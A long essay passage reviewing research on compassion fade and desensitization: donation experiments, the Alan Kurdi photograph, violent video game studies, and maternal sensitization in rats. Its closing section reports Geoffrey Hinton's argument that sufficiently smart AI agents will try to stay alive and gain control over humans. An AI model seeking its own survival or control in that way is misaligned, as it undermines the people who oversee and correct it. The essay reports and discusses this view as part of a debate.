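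People in the replication offered about $3 on average, and many offered the full $5, so they could not have offered more to one group even if they wanted to. The psychologist Gilad Feldman also worked on both failed replications, which makes them less independent than they appear. But both were large, so a strong effect should have shown up despite these problems.

In a peer review, Feldman lists other mixed results. Three studies by Moche and Västfjäll, with 1,508 participants in total, found no overall effect of identifying the victim. A later set of experiments on single victims found weak effects. In its Swedish sample, people said they would give more to one victim, but their actual donations did not differ.

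Feldman also describes a reanalysis by Maier and colleagues of an earlier meta-analysis. The original meta-analysis had put the identifiable victim effect at r = .05, which accounts for only a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. After adjusting for publication bias, Maier and colleagues reduced it to r = .002. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* warns that their statistical method can pull real effects towards zero, so the adjusted figure alone doesn't show that there is no effect. The new experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on that adjustment.

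Stories about individuals can still matter when real money is involved. In *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (Lee-Robbins and Adar, 2026), 460 people each watched one of three videos about hunger and displacement in Somalia and could then donate any part of a $2 bonus.

| Video | Average donation |
| --- | --- |
| Stories and photographs of individuals and families | $1.02 |
| Charts and statistics | $0.86 |
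| Half of each | $0.75 |

Only the difference in donations between the stories video and the mixed video was statistically reliable. If statistics simply numbed people, the statistics-only video should have raised the least. Sympathy was high after all three videos and did not differ reliably between them, so it probably does not explain the difference in donations. The mixed video may just have been less coherent, since it covered the same topics with half as much of each kind of material.

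Together, the experiments cast doubt on the idea that people generally give less as the number of victims rises. It is much clearer that they don't give enough more. Even in the replications that found no fall in giving, eight children received about as much in total as one child, leaving far less for each of the eight.

### Comparing appeals side by side

In most of these experiments, each person sees only one appeal. A donor who sees only an appeal for eight children has nothing to compare it with, and may not know whether eight is a lot. Meier cites a study of donations to save polar bears. People who considered saving either 100 or 200 bears offered about the same amount, but people who considered both options together offered twice as much to save 200.

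Garinther, Arrow and Razavi (2021) tested the same idea with people in need. In three online experiments, 1,348 participants each saw appeals for groups of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 12 people. They gave more to the larger groups. In one experiment the groups appeared in ascending order, so giving rose even as the appeals accumulated. Five appeals are too few to show much about habituation, but any weariness they caused was weaker than the effect of comparing the groups.

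This does not fit well with the idea that people suppress compassion because large groups are expensive to help, since twelve people still need more help than one when a donor sees them side by side. However, comparison may change how expensive helping seems. *How decision context changes the balance between cost and benefit increasing charitable donations* (Caserotti, Rubaltelli and Slovic, 2019) found that seeing two appeals together raised the perceived benefit of the more important one and lowered its perceived cost. Comparison also seems to work better than the teaching that Small and colleagues tried, which lowered giving overall.

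Butts and colleagues excluded experiments in which people compared groups of different sizes. Their meta-analysis may therefore describe a donor opening a single letter better than one browsing a website. Meier studied website appeals using more than 60,000 projects on GoFundMe, a crowdfunding site that displays many appeals in a grid. After allowing for each project's category and description, Meier found that projects with more people in their main picture raised as much money as those with fewer, and in some analyses more.

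The GoFundMe data have the considerable advantage of coming from real donations. But the number of people in a picture may not match the number who need help. For example, a photograph of a sick man with his wife and three children shows five people but only one patient. Organizers with large families may also have more friends to ask for money. Meier's results are evidence against a strong fade in ordinary online giving, but they don't show that donors count victims correctly.

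### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

On 2 September 2015, Alan Kurdi, a three-year-old Syrian boy whom news reports called Aylan, drowned as his family tried to reach Greece. A photograph of his body on a Turkish beach reached about 20 million people on social media within 12 hours. By then the war in Syria had lasted more than four years and killed an estimated 250,000 people.

The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees a month earlier, on 4 August, so its records cover donations before and after the photograph. The amounts below are daily averages in Swedish kronor (SEK) and exclude single gifts of more than SEK 1 million.

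| Period | Daily donations (SEK) | Multiple of the week before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week before the photograph | 34,284 | 1 |
| First week after | 1,908,437 | 55.7 |
| Second week after | 404,626 | 11.8 |
| Sixth week after | 57,990 | 1.7 |

In the first week, the fund received about 56 times its earlier weekly amount. The number of gifts rose more than a hundredfold, so the average gift shrank by more than 40%. The surge therefore came from many more people giving rather than from the usual donors giving more. By the sixth week, donations were no longer reliably different from their level before the photograph.

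Between 36,000 and 40,000 refugees sought asylum in Sweden each month during the period, so the need did not fall in the same way. Internet searches for "Syria" and "refugees" also rose sharply after the photograph and then declined, but were still above their August level at the end of September.

These figures cover one fund before and after one event. The fund was only a month old, so it had little history, and other refugee news that week could have added to the surge. But a jump this large within days is hard to explain without the photograph.

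Donors later returned to roughly their original level of giving, so the decline is not drift. Drift would mean that a similar photograph, with similar coverage, produced a smaller surge the next time.

### Why the donations stopped

Donations fell steeply at first and then more slowly, much as a habituating response does. If the increase over the earlier level had kept shrinking at the rate of the first two weeks, daily donations would have been about 35,000 SEK by the sixth week, but they were 57,990 SEK. Many processes produce roughly this curve, however, and two of them require no change in how anyone feels.

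Giving may also fall during a long crisis because news coverage declines, since people can't habituate to a photograph they no longer see. In terms of the care drive, the failure would come at the first step, noticing the need. Coverage and feeling can also affect each other, since editors may drop a story when readers stop clicking on it.

The other explanation is that the people most willing to give had already done so. Suppose 100,000 Swedes are each willing to give once, and every week 80% of those who have not yet given do so. The fund receives 80,000 gifts in the first week, 16,000 in the second and 3,200 in the third. Giving falls by 80% each week, close to the actual 79% drop between the first and second weeks, even though everyone cares as much as before. After the second week the actual decline slowed, perhaps because some people gave twice or took longer to decide.

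The Red Cross could separate these explanations with daily records of coverage and donors. If donations fell in step with coverage, lost coverage would be enough to explain the decline. If donations fell while coverage stayed high, the Red Cross could look at people who had seen the photograph many times but had not yet given. If habituation were the cause, these people would become less and less likely to start giving. But they would also be the people most reluctant to give in the first place, so a charity would get a clearer answer by randomly varying how often it sent people the same appeal.

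Another test would be to change the stimulus, which should restore a habituated response. Ye and colleagues point out that about 700 refugees drowned on 26 May 2016, and that this disaster received much less coverage and drew no compassionate response from politicians. People may have got used to drownings by then, but the disaster also had no single victim whom everybody recognized, and less coverage gave fewer people the chance to respond. A fair test of habituation would need another photograph of a child, shown as widely as the first.

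Surveying the same people twice has given some evidence for avoidance. In *The Role of Social Media in Shaping Solidarity and Compassion Fade*, Thomas, Cary and colleagues (2018) questioned 237 people in Australia in September 2015 and again in November 2016. Those who engaged less with the refugee crisis on social media over the year also came to identify less with supporters of refugees and to feel less outrage and sympathy. These changes predicted a loss of solidarity, measured by people's sense of standing with refugees and their willingness to donate or sign petitions.

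Distress predicted the drop in social media engagement, so people seem to have turned away because the crisis still upset them, not because they had habituated to it. But Thomas and colleagues measured distress only in the second survey, so they can't show that it came before the withdrawal. They also recruited participants from the mailing lists of two charities, and people who had never supported a charity might have disengaged for more mundane reasons.

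Twitter posts also show no simple loss of feeling through exposure. *After Aylan Kurdi* (2018) analysed 41,253 tweets from the week before the photograph, the week it appeared, and ten weeks later, at the time of the Paris terror attacks. Tweeting about death, threat and harm predicted more solidarity with refugees later. If dwelling on these subjects dulled people's concern, it should have predicted less. But people choose what to tweet about, and those who wrote most about the deaths may have been the most committed from the start.

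Habituation may have contributed to the decline, but the donation figures can be explained without it. Reduced news coverage and donors having already given could account for most of the fall, and the Australian survey suggests that some people also turned their attention away.

### Donors who kept giving

Monthly donors kept giving while the one-off donations fell. The number of people who signed up to give to the Swedish Red Cross every month rose from 106 in August 2015 to 1,061 in September. Almost all of them were still giving in January 2016, more than two months after donations to the refugee fund had returned to about their earlier level.

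The monthly donors may have kept giving without still feeling what they had felt in September, or even thinking about refugees, because a monthly payment continues until someone cancels it. They were probably also more committed than people who gave once. Researchers could measure the effect of the payment arrangement by inviting some new donors to give monthly and others to give once, with a reminder each month. If the two groups began equally concerned but the monthly donors gave more over the following year, the standing commitment would explain the difference.

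Butler expected practical habits to grow stronger as feelings weakened. A monthly payment also lets help continue as feelings weaken, but without building a habit, because the donor acts only once, while she is moved. She doesn't have to make a new decision each month, which tiredness, distress or a change in the news could disrupt.

The sums may be modest. If each of the 1,061 donors gave 100 SEK a month, they would contribute about 1.27 million SEK a year. The refugee fund received more than that on an average day in the first week after the photograph, and the donors would need more than ten years to match that week's total. The advantage of monthly giving is that the money keeps arriving when there is no photograph. But a fixed payment does not rise when a crisis gets worse, so the charity would still have to regain donors' attention to ask for more.

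## Violent games and films

Many people watch violence in films or act it out in games for fun. According to the desensitization hypothesis, this weakens their reactions to real violence and pain, which makes them less likely to help others and more likely to hurt them.

The hypothesis draws on exposure therapy. To treat a woman's fear of dogs, a therapist might have her look at photographs of dogs, then sit in a room with a calm dog, and finally stroke it. Nothing bad happens, and her fear gradually fades, a process psychologists call extinction. The general aggression model, an influential theory of media violence, predicts that violent games have a similar effect by accident. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues explain in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (2023) that, under this model, players' aversion to violence should gradually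 disappear because they repeatedly encounter it while enjoying themselves.

A weaker reaction can be useful. In the press release *Violent video games desensitize players to real-world violence* (2005), the psychologist Bruce Bartholow points out that surgeons and soldiers may need to overcome their aversion to blood and gore. He worries about other people losing this aversion, because it may stop them from hurting each other.

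For the hypothesis to hold, desensitization would have to transfer from fictional to real suffering, and habituation usually carries over only partly to new stimuli. In therapy, a woman who gets used to dogs has practised with dogs, and has correctly learned that most of them are harmless. A player also learns correctly that nobody suffers when a game character dies, but that gives him no reason to stay calm when a real person is bleeding.

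### Studies that found an effect

Carnagey, Anderson and Bushman (2007), in *The effect of video game violence on physiological desensitization*, had students play a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes and then watch a ten-minute film of real violence. HealthDay's *Violent Video Games Numb Players to Real-Life Brutality* reports that there were 257 students and that the film showed shootings, prison fights and police confrontations. The two groups did not differ before the film, but during it the students who had played a violent game had lower heart rates and sweated less.

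Lower arousal doesn't necessarily mean less compassion, since a student who stays calm while watching a shooting may be just as willing to help the victim. The violent games may also have differed from non-violent games such as 3D Pinball in other ways besides violence. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review, cites studies that compared violent and non-violent versions of the same game and found no significant difference in heart rate or sweating.

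*Chronic violent video game exposure and desensitization to violence* (Bartholow, Bushman and Sestir, 2006) reports a study of 39 male undergraduates who already played games. The students looked at neutral pictures, violent pictures (such as a man holding a gun to another man's head) and unpleasant pictures without violence (such as a dead dog). Those who usually played violent games had a smaller P300, but only in response to the violent pictures. The P300 is a brain wave that researchers use as a sign of how people evaluate what they see. This result fits habituation to one kind of stimulus better than a general lack of feeling.

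The students then competed against a made-up opponent at pressing a button, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with noise. Students with a smaller brain response to violence gave louder and longer blasts, even after the researchers allowed for how aggressive each student generally was. However, *Violent video games and the P300* (2021) reports no such desensitization in a comparison of 87 people.

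Only one of these early projects measured helping. In *Comfortably Numb*, Bushman and Anderson (2009) had 320 students play a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes and then fill in a long questionnaire alone. Yong (2009) reports in *Violent films and games delay people from helping others* that after three minutes, each student heard a recording of two actors of the student's own sex fighting outside the room. One actor apparently injured an ankle, and the other walked off.

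Students who had played a violent game took 73 seconds on average to come out and help, compared with 16 seconds for the others. They were no less likely to help, but they were less likely to report hearing the fight, and those who heard it rated it as slightly less serious. Some of the delay may therefore have come from not noticing the need rather than from indifference.

The averages probably come from a small share of the 320 students. Only 11% of those whose favourite games involved fighting came out to help, compared with 26% of those who preferred non-violent games. Most students seem to have stayed in the room whatever they had played, so a few slow helpers could have raised an average a lot. The difference between 11% and 26% is not evidence that games cause callousness, because the students had chosen their own favourites.

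Bushman and Anderson also staged an accident outside a cinema. A young woman with a bandaged ankle dropped her crutches, and the researchers measured how long it took someone to pick them up. All 162 people they observed helped. People leaving a violent film took 26% longer to help than people leaving a non-violent one. Techdirt's *Do Violent Media Make Viewers 'Comfortably Numb'?* gives the times as 6.89 and 5.46 seconds.

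The cinema study controlled well for self-selection, because people going in to see violent films helped as quickly as people going in to see other films. But as Yong points out, the researchers timing the help knew which film was showing, and bias could easily account for a delay of less than a second and a half. A delay that short would also make no practical difference to a woman who needed help picking up her crutches.

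### Two longer trials

If violent games cause lasting desensitization, people who rarely play games should change after playing one for several weeks. In *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 90 adults who played few or no games to play Grand Theft Auto V, which rewards violence; The Sims 3, which is about running a household; or nothing. After eight weeks, 77 people remained, and those in the Grand Theft Auto group had played for 35 hours on average.

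The researchers measured 52 outcomes, including aggression, empathy and mood, before the eight weeks, just after them and two months later. This gave 208 statistical tests, of which about ten should have reached significance by chance. Eight did, and only three of those were in the direction of harm. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Average scores for empathic concern fell slightly during the eight weeks, from 2.58 to 2.52 in the violent group and from 2.60 to 2.50 in the group that played nothing. Personal distress at others' troubles fell more between the first and last measurements, from 1.57 to 1.03 in the violent group and from 1.58 to 1.15 in the group that played nothing. Since distress fell in both groups, the decline was probably not desensitization caused by the game.

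Kühn and colleagues overstate their results when they call them strong evidence against harm. They calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the data are three times as likely if the game has no effect, and researchers usually treat anything lower as inconclusive. The average Bayes factors in this trial ranged from about 1.2 to 2.8. Participants also played at home, and could have spent their 35 hours driving around in the game without using violence.

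*The Myth of Blunted Gamers* (Kühn, Kugler and colleagues, 2018) reports brain scans from the same project. Participants saw photographs of hands using tools such as knives and staplers, sometimes with an injury, and versions of the same photographs redrawn to look like the game. The violent-game group's response to pain did not fall for either kind of picture. Desensitization limited to fiction should have weakened only the response to the drawings.

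Lengersdorff and colleagues controlled the violence more tightly. They recruited men aged 18 to 35 who had not played a violent game for at least a year, and 89 completed the study. Each man played in the laboratory for an hour at a time, seven times over two weeks. One group played Grand Theft Auto V with blood and screams and had to kill as many characters as possible. They killed 2,845 each on average. The other group played a version without violence and had to photograph the characters. Each kill or photograph earned the player half a cent.

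Before the first gaming session and at least a day after the last, the men lay in a scanner while another man appeared to receive electric shocks. He worked for the researchers, but the participants thought he was another volunteer. The participants also received some shocks themselves. They rated how painful each shock was for him and how unpleasant it was for them to watch. In the second scan they also rated violent and neutral pictures.

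| Measure | How many times likelier the data are if the violent game had no effect |
| --- | --- |
| Rating of the other man's pain | 3.1 |
| Unpleasantness of watching his pain | 7.7 |
| Unpleasantness of violent pictures | 6.6 |
| Activity in the front of the insula and midcingulate during his shocks | 2.3 to 7.0 |
| Activity in the amygdala during violent pictures | About 3 |

The ratings deserve more weight than the scans. The strength of a man's brain response in the first scan barely predicted its strength in the second. Lengersdorff and colleagues simulated what such unreliable measurements could detect. If violent games lowered empathy by 0.3 standard deviations, the brain data would detect the effect only 14% of the time and would wrongly favour "no effect" 30% of the time. The unpleasantness ratings would detect it 85% of the time and almost never wrongly favour "no effect".

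The men rated how unpleasant the shocks were for them to watch, which is also a more direct test of feeling than the Göttingen experiment's question about how much someone else's hand hurt. Across both groups combined, their ratings fell slightly between the two sessions, but the evidence for a real change was inconclusive. If the drop was real, it may have come from watching the same man get shocked again.

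Seven hours is not much play, however. Lengersdorff and colleagues note that habitual players can average 16 hours in two weeks, and they may do so for years. In *Exploring the impact of violence in video games* (2024), Roy and Coll accept the trial as solid evidence about men with little gaming experience, but say it is unclear whether women or people already drawn to violent games would respond the same way. Lengersdorff told PsyPost in *Brain imaging study challenges long held beliefs about negative effects* (2023) that any harm must require much more exposure or affect only vulnerable people.

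### Why the results differ

Studies of habitual players can't separate the effects of violent games from the traits of the people who choose them. A man who isn't much bothered by blood may enjoy violent games more and so play them more. But the men in Lengersdorff's trial, who avoided such games, rated themselves no more empathic than 132 other young men not selected for their gaming habits. If a lack of empathy strongly attracted men to violent games, the men who avoided them should have scored higher. A narrower trait, such as a tolerance for gore, may attract men to these games instead.

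Comparisons of habitual players with other people have produced conflicting results. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2017), in *Long-Time Exposure to Violent Video Games Does Not Show Desensitization*, scanned 18 players of violent games and 17 other people and found no difference between the groups' responses to others' pain. Szycik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2017), in *Lack of Evidence That Neural Empathic Responses Are Blunted in Excessive Users*, found no sign of blunted empathy in 15 heavy players. Studies this small could easily miss a modest difference.

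Another study did find a weaker brain response to painful pictures among habitual players. According to PsyPost's *People who frequently play Call of Duty show neural desensitization*, the researchers suggest that players may learn to suppress empathy because it interferes with their performance in the game. That would be motivated avoidance rather than habituation, and players who suppressed empathy to win might let it return after the game.

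Timing may matter more than the choice of participants. Kühn and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that people typically played for about 15 minutes and took the tests straight afterwards. Playing a violent game may bring violent thoughts to mind. This effect, called priming, may last less than five minutes, while stress from the game can last for hours. A scuffle outside the door may also sound mild by contrast with the killing on the screen, just as moderate grimaces seemed less painful to people who had been watching severe ones.

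The longer trials are evidence against drift, because the researchers waited at least a day before testing anyone. Reactions may still weaken during play, since ordinary habituation recovers with rest and could also produce an effect that is gone by the next day. A study of 12- to 16-year-olds in Amsterdam fits this pattern. Science in Poland reports that playing violent games briefly reduced their ability to take another person's perspective, but that the researchers found no consistent lasting harm to most of the skills they measured.

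An experiment that tested people immediately complicates this explanation. In *The impact of acute violent videogame exposure on neurocognitive markers* (Ritchie, Compton and colleagues, 2024), 46 adults played a violent or non-violent version of Grand Theft Auto V for an hour and then had their brains scanned. The researchers showed them more footage of the game in the scanner to keep its effect from wearing off. Neither empathy ratings nor activity in brain regions linked to empathy differed between the groups. But the researchers had chosen a sample size to detect a difference of nearly one standard deviation, so they could have missed the much smaller effects that other researchers report.

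| Study | Participants | Violent play | Time before the test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartholow and colleagues | Habitual players | Habitual | Not controlled | Weaker brain response to violence |
| Carnagey and colleagues | Students assigned to a game | 20 minutes | Minutes | Lower heart rate, less sweating |
| Bushman and Anderson | Students assigned to a game | 20 minutes | About 3 minutes | Slower helping |
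| Ritchie and colleagues | Adults assigned to a game | 1 hour | Minutes | No loss of empathy |
| Lengersdorff and colleagues | Novices assigned to a game | 7 hours | At least a day | No loss of empathy |
| Kühn and colleagues | Novices assigned to a game | About 35 hours | At least a day | No loss of empathy |

The experiments with the most play found no effect, though they should have found the largest one if small losses built up with exposure. Someone could still argue that losses appear only after hundreds of hours, or only in children. No trial has tested either claim, and it would be hard to justify assigning children to years of violent games.

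Meta-analyses have not settled the matter because they combine studies with very different designs. Anderson, Shibuya and colleagues (2010), in *Violent video game effects on aggression, empathy, and prosocial behavior*, found a correlation of .19 between violent games and lower empathy or greater desensitization. That accounts for less than 4% of the variation between people. Critics attribute even this correlation to selective reporting and biased analyses. In an experiment, a correlation of .19 would correspond to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between groups, and Lengersdorff's ratings should usually have detected a difference that large.

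Weaker empathy might not make players much more violent, either. *Analytical Robustness and Competing Interpretations in Violent Video Game Research* cites meta-analyses in which empathy accounts for only about 1% of the variation in aggression. The paper is part of a dispute, still active in 2026, about how to analyse long-term data on games, aggression and empathy.

### From fictional pain to real pain

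Players seem to distinguish fictional violence from real violence. In Lengersdorff's trial, participants rated violent scenes from the game about 63 points more unpleasant than neutral ones on a 100-point scale. The difference was about 85 points for photographs of real scenes. Men who had killed thousands of game characters distinguished between game and reality about as sharply as men who had only taken photographs.

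Reactions to violence and reactions to pain are also less closely related than the desensitization hypothesis suggests. Men who found the violent pictures more unpleasant tended to respond more to the other man's shocks, but the correlations were only .23 for how unpleasant they found watching him and .28 for how they rated his pain. A player could therefore get used to gore without losing much sympathy for someone in pain. His care drive would have habituated to one sign of need but could still respond to others, such as a groan or a frightened face.

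These experiments have their own problem with realism. Carnagey's students watched strangers on film and could not help them, and participants in Lengersdorff's scanner experiment could not help a man who was supposedly in real pain. Of the studies in the table, only Bushman and Anderson's gave people a chance to help someone they believed was hurt. It found that people helped more slowly but just as often, and this finding has been challenged. TIME's *Violent Video Games Don't Make Us Less Caring* reports a later study that found no loss of helping after violent games, but adds that dozens of others have found more aggression and less caring. Bushman told the magazine that the field is not really divided and that 95% of scientists agree with him.

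### Living and working with real violence

Exposure therapy depends above all on safety, and real violence, unlike a game, is not safe. A teenager who often hears gunfire near his home does not learn that it is harmless. He may still react less to it than a visitor would, but extinction is a poor explanation because the danger remains.

The teenager may have habituated to the noise, or he may have learned to keep his face still because showing fear invites trouble. Or he may be traumatized, since emotional numbness is also a symptom of post-traumatic stress. These explanations predict different reactions to a reminder, such as a car backfiring. If he has habituated, he should barely react. If he is hiding his fear, his heart should race while he appears calm. If he is traumatized, he may seem numb for most of the day but panic when he hears the sound. Researchers who asked him only how upset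 he feels about violence would record all three as desensitization.

Comparing neighbourhoods has the same weakness as comparing gamers. Teenagers in violent areas may also have less money, worse sleep and more trouble at home, any of which could dull their feelings. Researchers can't randomly assign families to dangerous streets, so they would have to follow the same teenagers as violence near them rose and fell.

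Content moderators are safer than these teenagers but see real victims, often for hours a day. Unlike donors, they can't avoid the material, because viewing it is their job. Their secondary traumatic stress should fall over time if they get used to the images and rise if the harm accumulates. Among the 131 moderators in the resilience programme, it did not change significantly.

The stable average does not rule out numbing or trauma, since some moderators may have grown numb while others grew more distressed. The questionnaire also counts avoidance of reminders as a symptom of stress, so it can't show whether a moderator who stops thinking about the victims after work is suffering or coping well. To find out whether moderators feel less, researchers would have to measure their reactions to new images of suffering, starting in their first week on the job, and include kinds of images they never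 see at work.

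## Maternal care, which can grow with exposure

Adult rats that have never had young usually avoid newborn pups and sometimes attack them. But after living with pups for about a week, many begin to look after them. They carry stray pups back to the nest, lick them and crouch over them as if to nurse, although they have no milk. Researchers call this increase in care after repeated contact "maternal sensitization."

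### Rats that start caring for pups

*Nonhormonal Basis of Maternal Behavior in the Rat* (Rosenblatt, 1967) reported that adult rats began to care for young pups after continuous contact with them. This happened in virgin females, males, females without ovaries and females without a pituitary gland, all after similar delays. The ovaries are the main source of estrogen and progesterone, and the pituitary releases prolactin, which drives milk production, so care can begin without a normal supply of these hormones.

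*Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* reports that earlier studies usually found a delay of about 6 to 8 days, with a range of 2 to 11. Age and sex affect the delay. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs*, a review that draws on the rodent research, gives one day for females about 20 days old and seven days for adult males. The review suggests that rats have a separate system that makes them withdraw from pups. Withdrawing may be useful in the wild, where a rat that is not the mother can't be sure the pups are related to it.

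Living with pups does not always make virgin females maternal. *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area* reports that virgins who lived with pups from the pups' birth still did not carry them back to the nest eight or nine days later. This may be because these pups were growing older, whereas researchers in the earlier studies had supplied fresh foster pups every day.

### How hormones and contact produce care

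A rat that has just given birth does not need a week of exposure to pups before she starts caring for them. In the last days of pregnancy, estrogen rises and progesterone falls, which primes the medial preoptic area, a small region near the base of the brain. *Hormonal and structural transformations in the caregiver's brain* describes an experiment in which Michael Numan and colleagues implanted estrogen in this region in females that had never given birth. These females began caring for pups sooner than females that received cholesterol in the same place or estrogen elsewhere in the brain.

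In Numan's model, which *The Maternal Brain* summarizes, the primed preoptic area suppresses the fear that the smell of pups provokes and activates the dopamine system that makes animals seek rewards. *A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* explains that the preoptic area also inhibits the nucleus accumbens, which normally restrains the ventral pallidum. This frees the ventral pallidum to help trigger maternal responses to pups.

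Pups then become highly rewarding. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* (Agrati and Uriarte, 2023) reviews experiments in which mothers kept pressing a lever that delivered pups. In the first week after birth, mothers preferred a chamber they associated with pups to one they associated with cocaine. Estrogen and progesterone stay low while the mother is nursing, but her care continues. *Transcriptome Sequencing in the Preoptic Region of Rat Dams* concludes that these hormones help start maternal care, while signals from the pups maintain it.

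Pregnancy and nursing produce long-lasting improvements in maternal behaviour, according to *Region-, neuron-, and signaling pathway-specific increases in prolactin responsiveness* (2011). Agrati and Uriarte also report that shortly after giving birth, experienced mothers prefer pups to a male more strongly than first-time mothers do.

A virgin rat has to overcome her avoidance of pups without the hormones of pregnancy, and habituation could be enough. Suppose she cares for pups only when her attraction to them is stronger than her fear. In the invented example below, her attraction stays at 4, while her fear starts at 10 and falls by 15% a day.

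| Days with pups | Attraction | Fear | Does she care for them? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 10.0 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 7.2 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 5.2 | No |
| 6 | 4 | 3.8 | Yes |

The rat begins to care for the pups on the sixth day, only because she has become used to them. If the hormones of pregnancy cut her initial fear to 5 and raised her attraction to 6, she would care for them at once. Habituation may also help some nurses. The Guangzhou nurse who stayed as far as she could from her first dead patient might look after dying patients better once she is less afraid of death.

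Contact also seems to strengthen mothers' attraction to pups. In one experiment that Agrati and Uriarte describe, researchers limited how long first-time mothers spent with their newborn litters. When these mothers then had to choose between pups and a male, they preferred the male, while undisturbed mothers preferred the pups. Pregnancy hormones had presumably already reduced fear in both groups, so the difference probably did not come only from getting used to pups.

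Care that comes from contact alone may be weaker than an ordinary mother's. In a similar test, females that had become maternal through contact chose the male, while mothers that had recently given birth chose the pups. But the researchers tested the first group at a sexually receptive stage of their normal cycle, so hormones at that stage could also explain the choice.

### Care declines as pups grow

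A mother rat spends less time licking, retrieving and nursing her pups as they become able to look after themselves, and she weans them at about three weeks. She may be habituating to them, but they also need less from her. To test whether the pups' age matters, researchers have replaced growing litters with younger ones.

In *Prolongation of Lactation in the Rat by Litter Replacement*, Nicoll and Meites gave 16 mothers six new four-day-old pups about every ten days. The mothers were still producing milk 70 days after giving birth, more than three times as long as usual. Nicoll and Meites estimated milk production from the pups' growth. Litters gained an average of 9.6 grams a day in the first ten days and 6.3 by the third ten-day period, but growth did not slow further over the next 40 days.

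Other experiments differed in how long mothers could keep going.

| Experiment | How long the mothers nursed | Milk production |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selye and McKeown, mice | About two months | Eventually too low to feed the young |
| Nicoll and Meites, 16 rats | Up to 70 days, when the experiment ended | Fell by about a third, then stayed level |
| Bruce, three rats | 9, 10 and 12 months | Steady |

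The physiologist Hilda Bruce reported her result in *General discussion*, a 1958 paper on suckling. Her rats nursed each foster litter for only a few days, shortly before the pups' eyes opened, so the demand for milk stayed nearly constant. The rats stopped producing milk only when she changed these conditions.

These experiments show that a rat can still nurse after more than two months of nursing. But they measured milk, and suckling stimulates milk production directly. A mother could keep feeding pups while becoming slower to fetch them or less willing to lick them.

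In *Interaction between Postpartum Stage and Litter Age on Maternal Caregiving*, Grieb, Holschbach and Lonstein (2018) gave litters aged one or eight days to mothers who had given birth one or eight days earlier, then observed the mothers' care five days later. The time since a mother had given birth affected how often she was with the pups and how often she stood over them. The researchers concluded that changes in care depend on the mother's state, cues from the pups and how the two interact. Younger pups can therefore prolong care without completely resetting it.

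Mother rats can also care for pups of two ages at once. A rat can conceive again within a day of giving birth, and may then raise a second litter before the first has left. Agrati and Uriarte report that these mothers give most of their care to the newborns, but also care for the older pups more than mothers with only one litter care for pups of that age. If the mothers had simply tired of pups, they should have given the newborns less attention.

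An experiment on the preoptic area gives the best reason to doubt that the drive wears out. When researchers temporarily inactivated this region soon after birth, mothers stopped retrieving their pups, licking them and building nests. Inactivating it 13 or 14 days after birth instead returned these activities to the level of the first days. Evidently, the mother's brain had kept the ability to provide intensive care, and the preoptic area had begun to suppress it.

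Most of the decline occurs because older pups need less, so it is not drift. But Agrati and Uriarte also cite evidence that mothers late in the nursing period care less for newborns than mothers early in it do. Newborns need the same care in both cases, so this part of the decline fits the definition of drift, at least until the mother has her next litter.

### Parental burnout

Human children need their parents for years, and some parents become worn out long before their children are independent. Psychologists describe parental burnout as overwhelming exhaustion from being a parent, emotional distance from one's children, loss of pleasure in being with them, and a sense of no longer being the parent one used to be. Unlike a rat, whose care declines as her pups need less of it, a burned-out parent may withdraw from a child who still needs as much care as before.

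*Parental Burnout* (Mikolajczak, Gross and Roskam, 2019) followed two groups of parents over time. Parents who were more burned out had more thoughts of escape later on, and were more often neglectful or violent towards their children. This is stronger evidence than a single survey, but parents reported their own behaviour, and something else, such as a failing marriage, could have contributed to both the burnout and the later neglect or violence.

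Long exposure to children does not seem to be enough to cause burnout. *Parental Burnout Around the Globe* (Roskam et al., 2021) surveyed 17,409 parents in 42 countries and found the highest burnout rates in individualistic Western countries, where families tend to be small. Parents there may get less help from relatives or expect more of themselves. As with nurses, parents' exhaustion may depend more on the conditions in which they provide care than on how much they care.

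### Hinton's proposal for maternal AI

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants developers to give AI something like a mother's care. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports a talk that Hinton gave in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton argued that any sufficiently smart AI agent will soon try to stay alive and gain more control, because both help it achieve its other goals. He said that people will not be able to dominate a system much more intelligent than they are, so it had better care about them: "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He also said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

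According to Zhao (2025), Hinton later said that evolution had put enormous effort into maternal instincts. He said a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for nurturing it, and she genuinely cares about it. Entrepreneur reports that Hinton has admitted he does not know how to build this into a machine.

He continued to make the case in 2026. In a February interview, he said that good things could happen if AI cared more about us than about itself, according to Mofibo's *Why AI needs to be nicer to us and develop 'maternal instincts'* (2026). He repeated the proposal in New York shortly before June, and TechNews' *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026) reports that it set off a dispute among cognitive scientists. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he again compared people to a helpless baby at a festival in Tenerife in October.

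According to TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that machines lack the chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms bound up with human maternal instincts. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees that a maternal AI is implausible but argues that the problem is not only biochemical. It argues that a machine that simulates emotions does so strategically, which is different from having emotional intelligence.

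Rosenblatt's rats cared for pups without the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, which weakens one version of Thagard's objection. But the rats still had living brains with circuits for maternal behaviour, so the experiments can't show whether a machine could feel anything for people, or whether it would need to feel anything to care for them. Researchers have built simple simulated agents that act on a partner's need, so at least the behavioural part of a care drive does not require a body like a rat's.

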